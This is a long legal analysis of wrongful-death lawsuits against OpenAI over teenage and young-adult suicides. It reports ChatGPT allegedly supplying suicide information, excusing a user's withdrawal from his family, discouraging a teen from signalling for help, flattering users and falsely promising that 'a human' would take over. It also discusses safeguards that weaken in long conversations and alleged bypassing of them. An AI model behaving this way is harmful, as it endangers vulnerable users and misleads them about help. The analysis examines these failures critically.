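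A private plaintiff can sue under this law only after losing money or property, and can't use it to collect damages. Amaurie's father can cite the subscription fee as the loss if Amaurie paid one, but if Amaurie used the free version, OpenAI can object that there was no such loss.

**Wrongful death and survival.** The log is central to the wrongful death claim because the last conversation took place within hours of the death. The survival claim covers any dependence or depression that ChatGPT caused, so it depends much more on the earlier weeks, for which public evidence is limited. The lawyers would need the survival claim to seek punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a family, because California doesn't normally allow them for wrongful death.

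### What Lacey wants from the court

Cedric Lacey is asking for money and a court order to change the product. Tech Justice Law gives no sum and doesn't list the changes. Judging by the allegations, they likely include ending conversations about suicide methods, alerting a person when a user is in danger, and warning parents.

The two requests could have different outcomes. A jury might award damages for what GPT-4o did in June 2025, while a judge might decide that an injunction is unnecessary because OpenAI has since replaced the model and added parental controls. A settlement could include money, product changes or both.

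### What is missing from the record

The complaint says Amaurie probably deleted earlier conversations. In the press release, his father's lawyers call "Joking and Support" one of the few he kept. The deletions don't show what the missing conversations contained. He could have been hiding his state of mind from his family, but many teenagers delete messages simply for privacy.

The log is direct evidence of the answers ChatGPT gave on 1 June, but for the weeks before that, the lawyers rely largely on how GPT-4o was designed. They argue that memory and flattery tend to create dependence, and that Amaurie became dependent because he used a product that had both. His relatives can describe how his behaviour changed, but only the conversations could show how often he turned to ChatGPT, what he told it and how it replied.

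OpenAI's own records could settle several of these points.

| Allegation | Evidence now public | What OpenAI's records could add |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT gave Amaurie information about suicide | The surviving log | A full copy, with times and the model used for each reply |
| He became dependent over several weeks | Lawyers' account of his withdrawal; GPT-4o's design | How often, how long and at what hours he used it |
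| Memory deepened the dependence | How the feature works in general | His settings, saved facts and the details added to each conversation |
| No alert went off and no human stepped in | No reported contact with the family | Filter scores, flags and any notes from reviewers |
| OpenAI failed to protect a minor | His age | The age on his account and any mention of it in his chats |

Some of the deleted conversations may still exist. OpenAI normally erases deleted chats within 30 days, but in May 2025 a federal judge in The New York Times's copyright case against the company ordered it to keep chats it would otherwise have erased. The order covered ordinary ChatGPT accounts and remained in force until late September. If Amaurie deleted his conversations in the last few weeks of his life, OpenAI may have had to preserve them.

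The records on alerts may be just as important. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports an allegation in the Raine case that OpenAI documented the themes of Adam's conversations and could flag messages for human review. If OpenAI kept similar data on Amaurie, his lawyers could see whether its software detected the danger on 1 June. It would be very damaging to the company if the software scored the risk as high and ChatGPT still gave a detailed answer. A low score would suggest that the software failed to detect a suicidal teenager even after ChatGPT had offered him a crisis line.

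The records could also weaken the family's case. Earlier conversations might contain more referrals to help, or show that Amaurie was struggling with something his family didn't know about. They might show that he used ChatGPT mostly for homework until the last few days, which would undercut the allegation of weeks of dependence. The jury could still read ChatGPT's answers in the last conversation for itself, so the lawyers might do better to base the case mainly on those answers and treat dependence as a secondary argument.

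Causation would still be open. The timing makes a link between the last conversation and Amaurie's death easy to believe, and his lawyers say he used what ChatGPT told him. OpenAI could argue that he had already decided to die and a refusal would not have changed the outcome. His lawyers could reply that people in a suicidal crisis are often ambivalent and a delay can save a life. A jury would have to decide what probably would have happened if ChatGPT had kept refusing, which no company record can directly show.

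### OpenAI's response and the state of the case

Ortutay reported that when the seven suits became public, OpenAI called the situations "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it was reviewing the filings to understand the details. The company did not give its own account of Amaurie's conversations then or in its reply to Wired. That may reflect legal caution and concern for his privacy, and it isn't evidence that the family's account is right.

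OpenAI supported the request to bring the ChatGPT cases together. On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy granted it and included Lacey's case in the coordinated proceeding. He also paused all the cases until a judge was assigned to manage them. During the pause, neither side could file discovery motions or continue to argue over whether the complaints were legally sufficient, but they still had to discuss any existing disagreements about discovery.

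In June 2026, Tech Justice Law announced that a suit over the death of Alice Carrier would join the proceeding. By early December, the Lacey case had not gone to trial, and no settlement or trial date had been made public.

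## The Shamblin case and safeguards in long conversations

Zane Shamblin died by suicide in Texas on 25 July 2025, aged 23. He left thousands of pages of ChatGPT logs, including a 69-page transcript of his last conversation. Most of Amaurie Lacey's conversations with ChatGPT are missing, so his father's lawyers have to infer how he came to rely on it. Shamblin's parents, Kirk and Alicia Shamblin, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in Los Angeles on 6 November 2025, the day Lacey's father filed in San Francisco. SMVLC and Tech Justice Law represent the Shamblins together with the Lanier Law Firm, which is not involved in the other six suits filed that day.

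Kuznia, Gordon and Lavandera reviewed nearly 70 pages of the transcript from the final hours, along with excerpts from the months before, for their CNN report *‘You’re not rushing. You’re just ready’*. The public account of Shamblin's last night therefore depends less on quotations chosen by lawyers than the account in the Lacey case does.

### From homework to confidant

Shamblin started using ChatGPT in October 2023 for homework. When he asked it a month later how it was going, it replied that it was a computer program and had no feelings. In January 2024 he said he had talked to his father about finding a therapist. ChatGPT praised his father's support and encouraged him to go ahead.

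The complaint dates the change to late 2024, some months after OpenAI released GPT-4o. By December, ChatGPT was greeting Shamblin in slang, and he had given it a nickname. His parents' lawyers blame GPT-4o's human-like style and its memory feature, which they say created the illusion of a confidant who understood him better than any person could. Shamblin's own writing style also contributed, because a language model tends to match the tone of the text it continues. The lawyers could argue that this matching is part of the defect. By the summer of 2025, he was telling ChatGPT that he used AI apps from 11 a.m. to 3 a.m. every day.

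Fortune reported that the seven suits claim harm even to people with no earlier mental health problems, but Shamblin had struggled at times before and had come close to suicide as a teenager. His parents noticed around Thanksgiving 2024 that he was withdrawn, and attributed this to the job market. In the note he left, he admitted that he had never applied for a job and said that he spent more time with AI than with people. OpenAI could point to all of this as evidence of other causes. But a defendant generally can't escape liability just because the person it harmed was unusually vulnerable, and the lawyers argue that ChatGPT made an existing depression worse.

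### The messages about his family

By June 2025 Shamblin had stopped answering his parents. His father asked the police to check on him, and on 17 June officers broke down his door. Shamblin phoned his parents in front of the officers and apologised, which was the last time they spoke.

The next day he woke to texts from them and asked ChatGPT how quickly he should reply. "You don't owe them immediacy," it answered. It also approved of him keeping his phone on "do not disturb" while his family tried to reach him. Landymore reports in *ChatGPT Encouraged a Suicidal Man to Isolate From Friends and Family* that ChatGPT similarly told him he didn't have to be present on his mother's birthday.

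The complaint alleges that ChatGPT repeatedly encouraged Shamblin to ignore his family. The published messages support a somewhat weaker claim, since in most of them ChatGPT excuses a silence he had already begun. On 4 July, when he felt guilty about more unanswered texts, ChatGPT offered to help him write a short message and said it might mean something to his family. The offer encouraged contact with them, though it was a very small step given his condition.

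The lawyers' best evidence here may be how ChatGPT's replies changed after January 2024, when it encouraged a plan Shamblin was making with his father. Eighteen months later, when he was in a much worse state, its replies made it easier for him to avoid his parents. Two exchanges can't prove that GPT-4o caused the difference. The full log could show whether the pattern holds across hundreds of exchanges, a comparison Lacey's lawyers can't make.

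### The last conversation

The conversation began just before midnight on 24 July and ended at 4:11 a.m. According to the Social Media Victims Law Center, ChatGPT titled it "Casual Conversation". Shamblin was alone in his parked car and wrote openly that he intended to die that night.

For most of those hours ChatGPT replied like a sympathetic friend who had accepted his decision. It asked about his last wishes and sometimes how much of the night was left. Occasionally it suggested that he could change his mind, and once it assured him that he wouldn't be weak for staying alive. But it also undercut two reasons to live that Shamblin raised. When he mentioned that his cat had kept him from suicide years earlier, ChatGPT described the cat waiting for him after death. When he regretted that he would miss his brother's graduation, it played down the loss.

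Shortly before 4 a.m., Shamblin wrote a farewell, and ChatGPT replied with a long, affectionate one. About ten minutes later he sent a more explicit version, which triggered the first safeguard response, a promise to let "a human take over from here". He repeated the message, and ChatGPT gave him a crisis line number for the first time that night, more than four hours into the conversation. When he pasted the message in once more at 4:11, ChatGPT went back to praising him and said goodbye.

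No human took over, and the complaint alleges that ChatGPT had no such feature. Shamblin had seen the same promise in early July and asked whether it was real. ChatGPT told him that it couldn't bring in a human itself and that the message appeared automatically. This is weak evidence of how the system worked, because a language model usually can't inspect the software around it. OpenAI's records should show whether a filter inserted the promise or the model wrote it. Either is bad for the company, because a person who believes help is on the way may wait for it instead of calling someone.

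### What the lawyers build on the transcript

Because the conversation was long, the lawyers can point to many moments when a safer product could have intervened. They argue that OpenAI had workable alternatives, such as ending conversations about self-harm and referring emergencies to someone who could help. The parents ask for a court order that would require ChatGPT to end such conversations automatically and to notify an emergency contact when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. They also want OpenAI to include safety information in its marketing.

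Ending the conversation is the more debatable of these remedies, because it could leave a suicidal person alone in the middle of the night. Kuznia and colleagues report that OpenAI trained the first versions of ChatGPT, in 2022, to decline questions about self-harm. OpenAI later told its models to let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support and offer crisis resources. That approach is reasonable if the models do all three, but on his last night Shamblin got hours of listening, with almost no encouragement to seek support and almost no crisis resources.

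The tone of the replies supports the claim that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to seem human. According to McGuireWoods, the complaint alleges that ChatGPT romanticised Shamblin's thinking, praised his preparations and repeatedly asked whether he was ready. A crisis line number has little effect among such messages, and even less when it comes so late. Marquez-Garrett told CNN that nobody knows whether Shamblin called the number, but that it was very unlikely so close to the end.

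Tech Justice Law's *Shamblin v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, a summary of the case by the parents' lawyers, says that ChatGPT provided "detailed instructions". CNN's much longer account of the transcript describes affection and encouragement, but no instructions. If CNN's account is complete on this point, Shamblin's parents have to show that encouragement contributed to a death their son had already planned, whereas Amaurie Lacey's father can argue that ChatGPT supplied information his son lacked.

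Ayanian (2026), in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, expects the negligence and wrongful death claims to depend on causation. As in the Lacey case, OpenAI could argue that Shamblin had made his decision before the conversation began, since he had already written his note and made his preparations. His parents' lawyers could point to the four hours he then spent talking to ChatGPT. The transcript gives a jury more evidence on this question than the Lacey log does, because it shows him hesitating and how ChatGPT responded each time.

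### The manslaughter claim

All four November complaints over a death accuse OpenAI of breaking California's law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. According to the lawyers' memorandum, which appears with the San Francisco Superior Court order, only the Shamblin complaint also cites section 192(b) of the Penal Code, which covers involuntary manslaughter. The parents use this criminal statute in their civil suit to support a claim of negligence per se, alleging that OpenAI and Altman broke it by releasing the product.

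The memorandum gives no reason for the difference, but the two statutes require different states of mind. Aiding a suicide must be deliberate, which is hard to prove when no employee read the messages. Involuntary manslaughter, as Shouse Law Group explains, requires criminal negligence but no intent to kill. For example, a landlord who lets a flat knowing that its boiler leaks carbon monoxide could be guilty of manslaughter if the tenant dies, even if he didn't want her to die. The parents therefore wouldn't have to prove intent under the second statute, and a transcript this long probably makes recklessness easier to argue than a few answers would.

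IBTimes UK's *Parents Sue ChatGPT After Son's Suicide* reports that Marquez-Garrett has said a human who behaved as ChatGPT did would face a manslaughter investigation. The comparison is powerful, but OpenAI and Altman are accused of carelessness in testing and releasing GPT-4o more than a year earlier, not of ignoring messages they read that night.

The claim may also add little to the parents' chances of winning, because a jury that found criminal negligence would already have grounds to find ordinary negligence, which is less serious. The accusation could have more effect on how a jury sees OpenAI and on the punitive damages the parents are seeking.

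### Why safeguards can weaken

On 26 August 2025, the day Adam Raine's parents sued, OpenAI published the blog post *Helping people when they need it most*. OpenAI wrote that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training "may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, it said, the model might correctly offer a hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented.

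This is unsurprising, since a language model predicts each reply from the text it is given. At the start of a conversation, that text is mostly OpenAI's instructions and one message from the user. After several hours, it is mostly the conversation itself, including many of the model's own replies. If those replies were warm and accepting, another such reply becomes more likely, even if OpenAI's instructions call for a different response.

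Another possible cause is safety training based mostly on short examples, which a model may not apply well on the two-hundredth message. A model can also take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the software may drop the earliest messages from a very long conversation, including any warning signs in them.

Shamblin's log only partly fits OpenAI's description. It fits well over the eight weeks as a whole, since ChatGPT mentioned a crisis line, deep in a long reply, when he first hinted at suicide on 2 June, but took hours to mention one on his last night. Within that night, however, the order was the reverse of OpenAI's example, because the first safeguard was triggered only near the end, when the conversation was longest.

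Length alone therefore can't explain what happened. Shamblin opened the conversation by asking whether ChatGPT remembered an earlier one, so the Memory feature may have carried over the earlier tone. A separate filter may have reacted only to his most explicit wording. Chance probably mattered too, because he sent much the same message three times in the last minutes and got three different kinds of reply. These explanations call for different fixes, since limiting conversation length, for example, wouldn't help a filter catch the first plain statement of intent. The parents' lawyers will need OpenAI's internal records as well as the transcript to propose a safer design convincingly.

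### The update OpenAI withdrew

Sycophancy could explain why ChatGPT went along with Shamblin so readily. OpenAI had already failed publicly in this way. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and endorse poor ideas, and it began withdrawing the update three days later. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed in a later suit, quotes the company's admission that the model had become overly supportive.

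OpenAI explained the cause in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). For this update, it had started scoring replies in training partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Such ratings can favor agreeable replies, and they weakened the score that had limited flattery. The update did well in automated tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update.

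The update matters to Shamblin's case because of what OpenAI knew by early May 2025. The company had by then said publicly that sycophancy could raise concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance, which helps the parents' claim that it failed to warn users of a known risk. The update can't account for what happened to Shamblin, because ChatGPT was already talking to him like an old friend in December 2024, and his last conversation took place almost three months after OpenAI withdrew the update.

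The same episode also makes it harder to prove that OpenAI's "deliberate design choices" caused the harm. The Star's *'Artificial evil'* (2025) notes that all seven complaints make this allegation in an identical sentence at the end of their first paragraph. OpenAI describes the April update as a training mistake that it reversed within days. However, a former employee told CNN anonymously that OpenAI had not given mental health enough priority. The parents' lawyers could question such people under oath, which would provide much stronger evidence than an anonymous quotation.

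### How large the problem is

*LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models perform in longer conversations. The researchers split the instructions for tasks such as writing code and solving maths problems into pieces, and a simulated user revealed one piece per message. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, performance was on average 39% lower than when the models received the full instructions at once. Putting all the pieces into a single message removed most of the loss, so the loss came mainly from spreading them over several messages. Models tended to commit to an early guess and then failed to recover from it.

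None of those tasks involved a person in distress, so the 39% is not a failure rate for suicide safeguards. But the study shows that a model can handle a task well in one message and badly over several, so a company can't rely on single-message tests to show that a chatbot is safe in a long conversation.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared 11 models with human advisers in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. The models endorsed what users had done about 50% more often than people did. The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. Participants who got a sycophantic chatbot became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its replies more highly and were more willing to use it again.

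This is the closest experimental parallel to ChatGPT's messages about Shamblin's family. But the participants had ordinary quarrels and brief conversations, and being less willing to apologise is much less serious than cutting off one's parents. The finding about ratings may be more useful to the lawyers, since it supports the idea that training on users' approval encourages flattery.

Later models improved on both problems without eliminating them. In its system card for GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI reported that sycophancy in real conversations had fallen by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users compared with the latest GPT-4o. That October it said its updated model remained more than 95% reliable in long conversations on sensitive subjects. OpenAI produced these figures itself, and they describe models it has since replaced, so they don't show how ChatGPT would behave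 in December 2026 in the fourth hour of a conversation like Shamblin's.

### OpenAI's reply and the state of the case

OpenAI told CNN that it was reviewing the filings and that in early October it had updated ChatGPT's default model to recognise distress better, calm conversations down and direct people to real-world support. Its statement did not address the transcript. *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts* (Rinkerman, 2026) reports that in May 2026 OpenAI introduced an optional feature that may alert a person an adult user has chosen. The feature comes close to one of the parents' demands but leaves the choice to the user.

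The Shamblin case and Lacey's are now part of the same coordinated proceeding in San Francisco. By early December 2026, no trial date or settlement in the Shamblin case had become public.

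## The Raine case and OpenAI's defence

Ten weeks before the Lacey and Shamblin families sued, Matthew and Maria Raine of California filed the first wrongful death suit against OpenAI, over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Edelson PC, a Chicago law firm, leads the case, and Marquez-Garrett is not involved. The original *Complaint* (2025), filed on 26 August, also lists Meetali Jain and two colleagues at the Tech Justice Law Project as the family's lawyers. Edelson, Wade-Scott and colleagues' *First Amended Complaint* (2025), which replaced it that October, lists only Edelson PC.

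Later suits borrowed from this one. For example, the claims over Amaurie Lacey's death repeat word for word the original complaint's description of a memory that "stockpiled intimate personal details". The case also drew OpenAI's fullest public defence.

### Adam's conversations with ChatGPT

Adam started using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, for geometry, chemistry and Spanish grammar, and had a paid subscription. By late autumn he was telling it that he was lonely and had felt nothing when his dog and his grandmother died. In December he wrote that the possibility of suicide calmed him when he was anxious. ChatGPT replied that he wasn't alone and that many anxious people find comfort in imagining an "escape hatch". According to the amended complaint, ChatGPT was giving him information about suicide methods by January.

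Between 22 March and 4 April 2025, Adam told ChatGPT about four suicide attempts. On 27 March he wrote that he wanted to leave something in his room so someone would find it and stop him. ChatGPT asked him not to, and suggested their conversation should be the first place where someone really saw him. This may be the most damaging reply in the log, because Adam had thought of a way to get help and ChatGPT discouraged it. He died on 11 April, a few hours after a conversation in which ChatGPT allegedly assessed his preparations and offered to improve them.

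Other replies were protective. ChatGPT warned him that one attempt could still endanger his life and suggested medical attention. Earlier in March it had told him the part of him that hesitated was worth listening to. According to a New York Times report copied in the AI Incident Database, Adam's father saw messages "again and again" in the chats encouraging Adam to contact a helpline. The family argues that ChatGPT gave such advice and then continued the conversation anyway.

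Matthew Raine testified at the same Senate hearing as Megan Garcia. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that a "homework helper" had turned into a confidant and then a "suicide coach". His lawyers divide the story into the same three stages. Their amended complaint is inconsistent about when ChatGPT offered to help Adam write to his parents, placing the conversation five days before his death in one passage and one day before in another. OpenAI's records should settle the date.

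### Turning the log into numbers

The Raines have months of conversations, whereas Lacey's father has only a few. This gives the Raines' lawyers much more evidence, but they can be accused of picking the worst replies out of thousands. Tallies partly address this criticism because they cover the whole log.

By the lawyers' count, Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, about six times as often. Part of the difference is probably because ChatGPT's replies are usually much longer than the messages they answer, and because a reply that recommends a suicide helpline also mentions suicide. Such recommendations can't explain most of the total, though. If ChatGPT directed Adam to help 100 times and used the word twice each time, that would account for 200 of the 1,275 mentions. Suicide was clearly a frequent subject, but to find out who kept raising it, the lawyers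 would need to count the conversations in which ChatGPT mentioned suicide before Adam did.

Other figures come from OpenAI's moderation software, which gives each message a score for its confidence that the message belongs in a category such as violence or self-harm. A high self-harm score doesn't mean the writer is likely to attempt suicide, since a school essay about suicide could also score highly. According to the amended complaint, the software flagged 377 messages for self-harm, of which 181 scored above 50% and 23 above 90%. The lawyers don't explain what score was enough for a flag, though more than half of the flagged messages scored 50% or less.

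The lawyers present these figures as a record of what OpenAI's systems detected while Adam was alive, but they don't explain in the amended complaint how they got the scores. They may have run Adam's log through OpenAI's moderation software after his death, since the company also offers it to outside developers. Fortune (2025) reported the same totals the day after the family sued, before discovery could have produced OpenAI's internal records.

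Scores that the lawyers generated themselves would show that OpenAI had software that could recognise the danger, which would help prove that a safer design was possible. But only OpenAI's own records can establish that the company received a warning about Adam and ignored it.

The lawyers also say that flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. Adam's use of ChatGPT rose too, from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April. The proportion of flagged messages may therefore have changed little, which weakens the suggestion that the conversations grew steadily darker. But 20 flags a week is still alarming, and by March a simple count of his flags would have given ample reason to alert someone.

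The weekly figures also fit poorly with the total of 377 flags. A steady rise from two or three flags a week to 20 over those 19 weeks would produce only about 210. Either some weeks were far above 20, or the total includes ChatGPT's own messages, and a jury would need to see the underlying data to tell which.

The amended complaint, citing OpenAI's documentation, claims that the software detects self-harm content with "up to 99.8% accuracy". That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because if two messages in a thousand concern self-harm, software that never flags anything is also 99.8% accurate. The software gave a self-harm score of 0% to a photograph of his preparations that Adam uploaded on his last night. The score weakens the lawyers' allegation that OpenAI detected the crisis as it happened, but it supports their design defect claim, because the software would have missed the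 danger when it mattered most.

The allegations about Memory may help the family's case more than any score. The lawyers say the feature had recorded that Adam was 16 and that he called ChatGPT his "primary lifeline". They also say that by March he was using ChatGPT for an average of 3.7 hours a day, often past 2 a.m. If OpenAI's records confirm these claims, the company will struggle to argue that ChatGPT could not have detected that its user was a child who depended on it.

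### The release of GPT-4o

The lawyers blame the failure on competition with Google. In spring 2024, they allege, Altman learned that Google would present a new model on 14 May. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later in the year, but he moved the launch to 13 May. The company then allegedly squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. The lawyers say Altman overruled staff who asked for more time for red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

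People who worked at OpenAI support parts of this account. The amended complaint quotes an employee who said the company had planned the launch party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch". The team that tested for catastrophic risks admitted its work had been "squeezed". Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, resigned the day after the launch. Jan Leike, who co-led a safety team, left a few days later and said publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". However, the lawyers rely on press reports for the one-week figure, and they cite no document for the claim that Altman overruled anyone.

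It's also unclear whether the rushed launch contributed to Adam's death. Even with an extra month, a team looking for catastrophic risks might never have simulated a conversation with a suicidal teenager. The lawyers point out that OpenAI's published Preparedness Framework, its rules for testing for such risks, required outside auditors for high-risk systems, but they don't say that GPT-4o counted as one. And Adam died eleven months after the launch, which gave OpenAI plenty of time to find the problem. That makes the rushed launch a weaker explanation for his death, but it also makes OpenAI's failure to fix the product harder to excuse.

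The lawyers draw a more direct link from test results in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, its safety report on that model. GPT-4o handled requests for self-harm instructions correctly 100% of the time in single-message tests, but 73.5% of the time in tests with several rounds of messages.

The lawyers infer that OpenAI tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single messages before the launch. If internal records confirm this, the family would have a link between skipped tests and harmful replies, which Lacey's lawyers also need. The 73.5% figure needs some caution, because the later test may also have used harder requests, and the figure is not a failure rate for ordinary conversations.

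### The rules on suicide conversations

The family's amended complaint kept the same seven legal claims but added a more serious accusation, that OpenAI had deliberately loosened its rules on suicide twice before Adam died. The accusation concerns OpenAI's published guidelines for its models, which since May 2024 have appeared in a document called the Model Spec. The lawyers quote the guidelines at length, so readers can compare the lawyers' interpretation with OpenAI's wording.

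| Version | OpenAI's wording, as quoted in the *First Amended Complaint* | The lawyers' reading |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines from July 2022 | Refuse requests for content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm | ChatGPT had to refuse any discussion of suicide |
| Model Spec, May 2024 | Let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support and offer crisis resources; do not "change or quit the conversation" | ChatGPT had to keep the user talking no matter what |
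| Model Spec, February 2025 | Similar advice, in more detail; "try to prevent imminent real-world harm" | Suicide was no longer a forbidden subject |

The lawyers overstate the 2022 rule. It covered content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm, and a boy who writes that he is lonely and thinks about death isn't obviously asking for any of that. The guidelines also include the phrase "you should still take on a task", which suggests that OpenAI wrote them for people preparing training examples. ChatGPT may still have refused a wider range of requests in practice.

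But OpenAI did deliberately change ChatGPT's rules for conversations about suicide. eWeek's *OpenAI Sued By Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports that a member of the company's safety team had explained the change to The New York Times before the Raines sued. Users who mentioned suicide found it jarring when ChatGPT cut them off, so OpenAI trained it to keep talking while directing them to helplines.

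The dispute is therefore mostly about motive. The lawyers say OpenAI wanted to keep people using the product, while the staff member explains the rules by what helps a person in distress. Internal messages from the time would be much better evidence than the wording of the rules, which fits either motive.

The February 2025 change is less clear-cut than the lawyers suggest. OpenAI left self-harm off its list of disallowed content and put it in a section on "risky situations". But the lawyers acknowledge that the same version included a rule that ChatGPT "must not encourage or enable self-harm". It also included an instruction to avoid advice that could lead to immediate physical harm. If ChatGPT gave Adam the information the family describes, it broke the rules OpenAI had published at the time.

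This undermines the allegation that OpenAI programmed ChatGPT to behave as it did. The family can still make a simpler argument, which may be easier to prove, that ChatGPT failed to meet OpenAI's own standard. OpenAI can hardly defend the replies by saying it intended them.

The lawyers call the rules contradictory because ChatGPT had to keep talking about self-harm without enabling it. But a good counsellor does this, staying with a person while refusing to help them die. The lawyers' objection is stronger if it is about whether GPT-4o could do this in practice. They note that ChatGPT refuses to reproduce song lyrics or the full text of a copyrighted book, so OpenAI knew how to make it refuse consistently. Refusing a request doesn't end the conversation, though, and a user who can't get the lyrics can still ask for something else.

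The timing of the changes doesn't fit the family's account well either. They say Adam's use "skyrocketed" after February, but their figures compare January with April, so they include several weeks before the change. They also say ChatGPT was discussing methods with him by January. Adam didn't start using ChatGPT regularly until four months after the May 2024 change, so his log allows little or no comparison with the older rules. A Model Spec only sets out how OpenAI wants its models to behave, so the lawyers still need to find out what the company changed in GPT-4o's training, and when.

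The two accusations are also hard to reconcile. Haste might explain a badly drafted rule in May 2024, but not why OpenAI kept the instruction never to quit the conversation nine months later. For the February version, the family has to argue that OpenAI knew what it was doing. Proving that would be worse for the company, particularly on punitive damages, but it is harder than proving carelessness.

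### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025, responding to the complaint's allegations and setting out its defences. The defences are as untested as the allegations. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company called Adam's death a tragedy but argued that a "full reading of his chat history" showed ChatGPT had not caused it.

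OpenAI mainly argues that Adam's death had other causes. Adam had told ChatGPT that he had shown serious risk factors for self-harm, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he used it. He had also said that he got detailed information about suicide from other sources, including another AI platform and a website. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that OpenAI also wrote that Adam told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted and that they had ignored him.

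The company also defended its safeguards. It said ChatGPT had directed Adam to "crisis resources and trusted individuals more than 100 times".

OpenAI's defence also cites its terms of use. TechSpot reports that OpenAI argued Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to the harm. Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* lists the terms, which restrict use by people under 18 and forbid use for suicide or self-harm. Under the terms, use of ChatGPT is "at your sole risk", and users should not treat its output as their only source of truth.

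OpenAI said in its blog post that day that the family had presented "selective portions" of the log, and that its answer to the lawsuit supplied the missing context, including "difficult facts about Adam's mental health and life circumstances".

### The family's reply

Jay Edelson, the family's lead lawyer, called OpenAI's answer "disturbing". According to PC Gamer, he said OpenAI was trying to blame everyone else, even Adam, for using ChatGPT the way the company had designed it to work. Stocktwits reports that he also told CNBC OpenAI had ignored "all of the damning facts" the family had put forward.

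Edelson has a strong case on the terms of use. OpenAI had published rules on how ChatGPT should respond when someone talked to it about suicide, so it can hardly call such conversations unforeseeable. California law also usually lets minors cancel contracts, so Adam's acceptance of the terms may have little legal effect. OpenAI also says that he bypassed its safeguards, but the amended complaint alleges that ChatGPT itself suggested how.

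OpenAI has the stronger factual argument about Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts. The amended complaint itself quotes him as saying he had been suicidal since he was about 11. His lawyers can answer that he had lived with such thoughts for about five years, and that the four attempts they describe all came after months of conversations with ChatGPT. This order of events fits their theory but doesn't prove it, because depression can worsen in the teenage years without a chatbot. The lawyers can also point out that Adam had told ChatGPT he planned to die in August. He died in April, so there might have been months in which to help him.

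The log is weak evidence for the claim in OpenAI's summary that people ignored Adam, though it is good evidence of how alone he felt. He describes trying to get his mother to notice an injury and says that she didn't react, but she may not have noticed it. ChatGPT agreed with his interpretation and told him, "You're not invisible to me." Adam also told ChatGPT that it was the only one who knew about his attempts.

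OpenAI's count of more than 100 directions to seek help has similar limits to the family's counts. The Washington Post analysed Adam's account data, which it got from his parents' lawyers. According to Free Press Journal's *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT*, the Post found that ChatGPT gave 74 warnings about suicide and mentioned one method 243 times. The 74 warnings don't necessarily contradict OpenAI's count, which also includes suggestions to talk to someone Adam trusted.

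Neither figure shows what happened next. A referral to a helpline could have ended the discussion of methods that night, or ChatGPT could have given the information in its next reply. The amended complaint repeatedly describes the second pattern and alleges that ChatGPT often gave no warning, even at the start of an exchange. Even if OpenAI's 100 referrals had all followed flagged messages, most of the 377 flagged messages would not have received one. A useful count would show how often ChatGPT gave dangerous information after it had identified Adam as at risk.

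The lawyers also reject OpenAI's explanation, published on the day of the lawsuit, that safeguards can weaken in long conversations. They call it a distraction from the decision to drop the older refusal rule, but elsewhere in the same document they use it as an admission that OpenAI knew of a dangerous flaw. A jury could accept both points, since a product can have a bad rule and also follow it unreliably, but each would call for a different remedy.

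OpenAI's objection about missing context became somewhat weaker in December 2025. In an update to its blog post, the company said the Raines had chosen to keep only part of the transcripts sealed, and that it would follow the court's decision on what to make public. The family's lawyers did choose the excerpts in the complaint, but the Raines probably wouldn't want most of the log made public if they expected it to destroy their case.

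### The case since the answer

The two sides had already clashed over discovery. In September 2025 OpenAI asked the Raines for video of Adam's memorial services, a list of the people who attended, and the names of everyone who had supervised him in the previous five years. Edelson called the requests "despicable". Teachers and coaches could be relevant witnesses to Adam's state of mind, but what OpenAI could learn from a video of his memorial is much less clear.

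The Raines opposed joining the coordinated proceeding, but Judge Murphy included their case, so his pause delayed the oldest suit too. At a hearing in July 2026, a judge in San Francisco began to plan how the cases would proceed. Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, reported that the litigation could last for years.

By early December 2026, the Raine case had no public trial date, settlement or ruling on whether OpenAI was responsible for Adam's death. The company's internal moderation records were not public either, so it remained unclear whether its software had flagged Adam's messages while he was alive.

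## The Habib case and OpenAI's new safeguards

Adam Raine, Amaurie Lacey and Zane Shamblin died before OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Rabieh, Lebanon, died by suicide on 22 April 2026. By then OpenAI had also begun to estimate its users' ages and had withdrawn GPT-4o from ChatGPT. If the allegations in his family's lawsuit are true, those changes didn't protect him, and the danger wasn't limited to GPT-4o.

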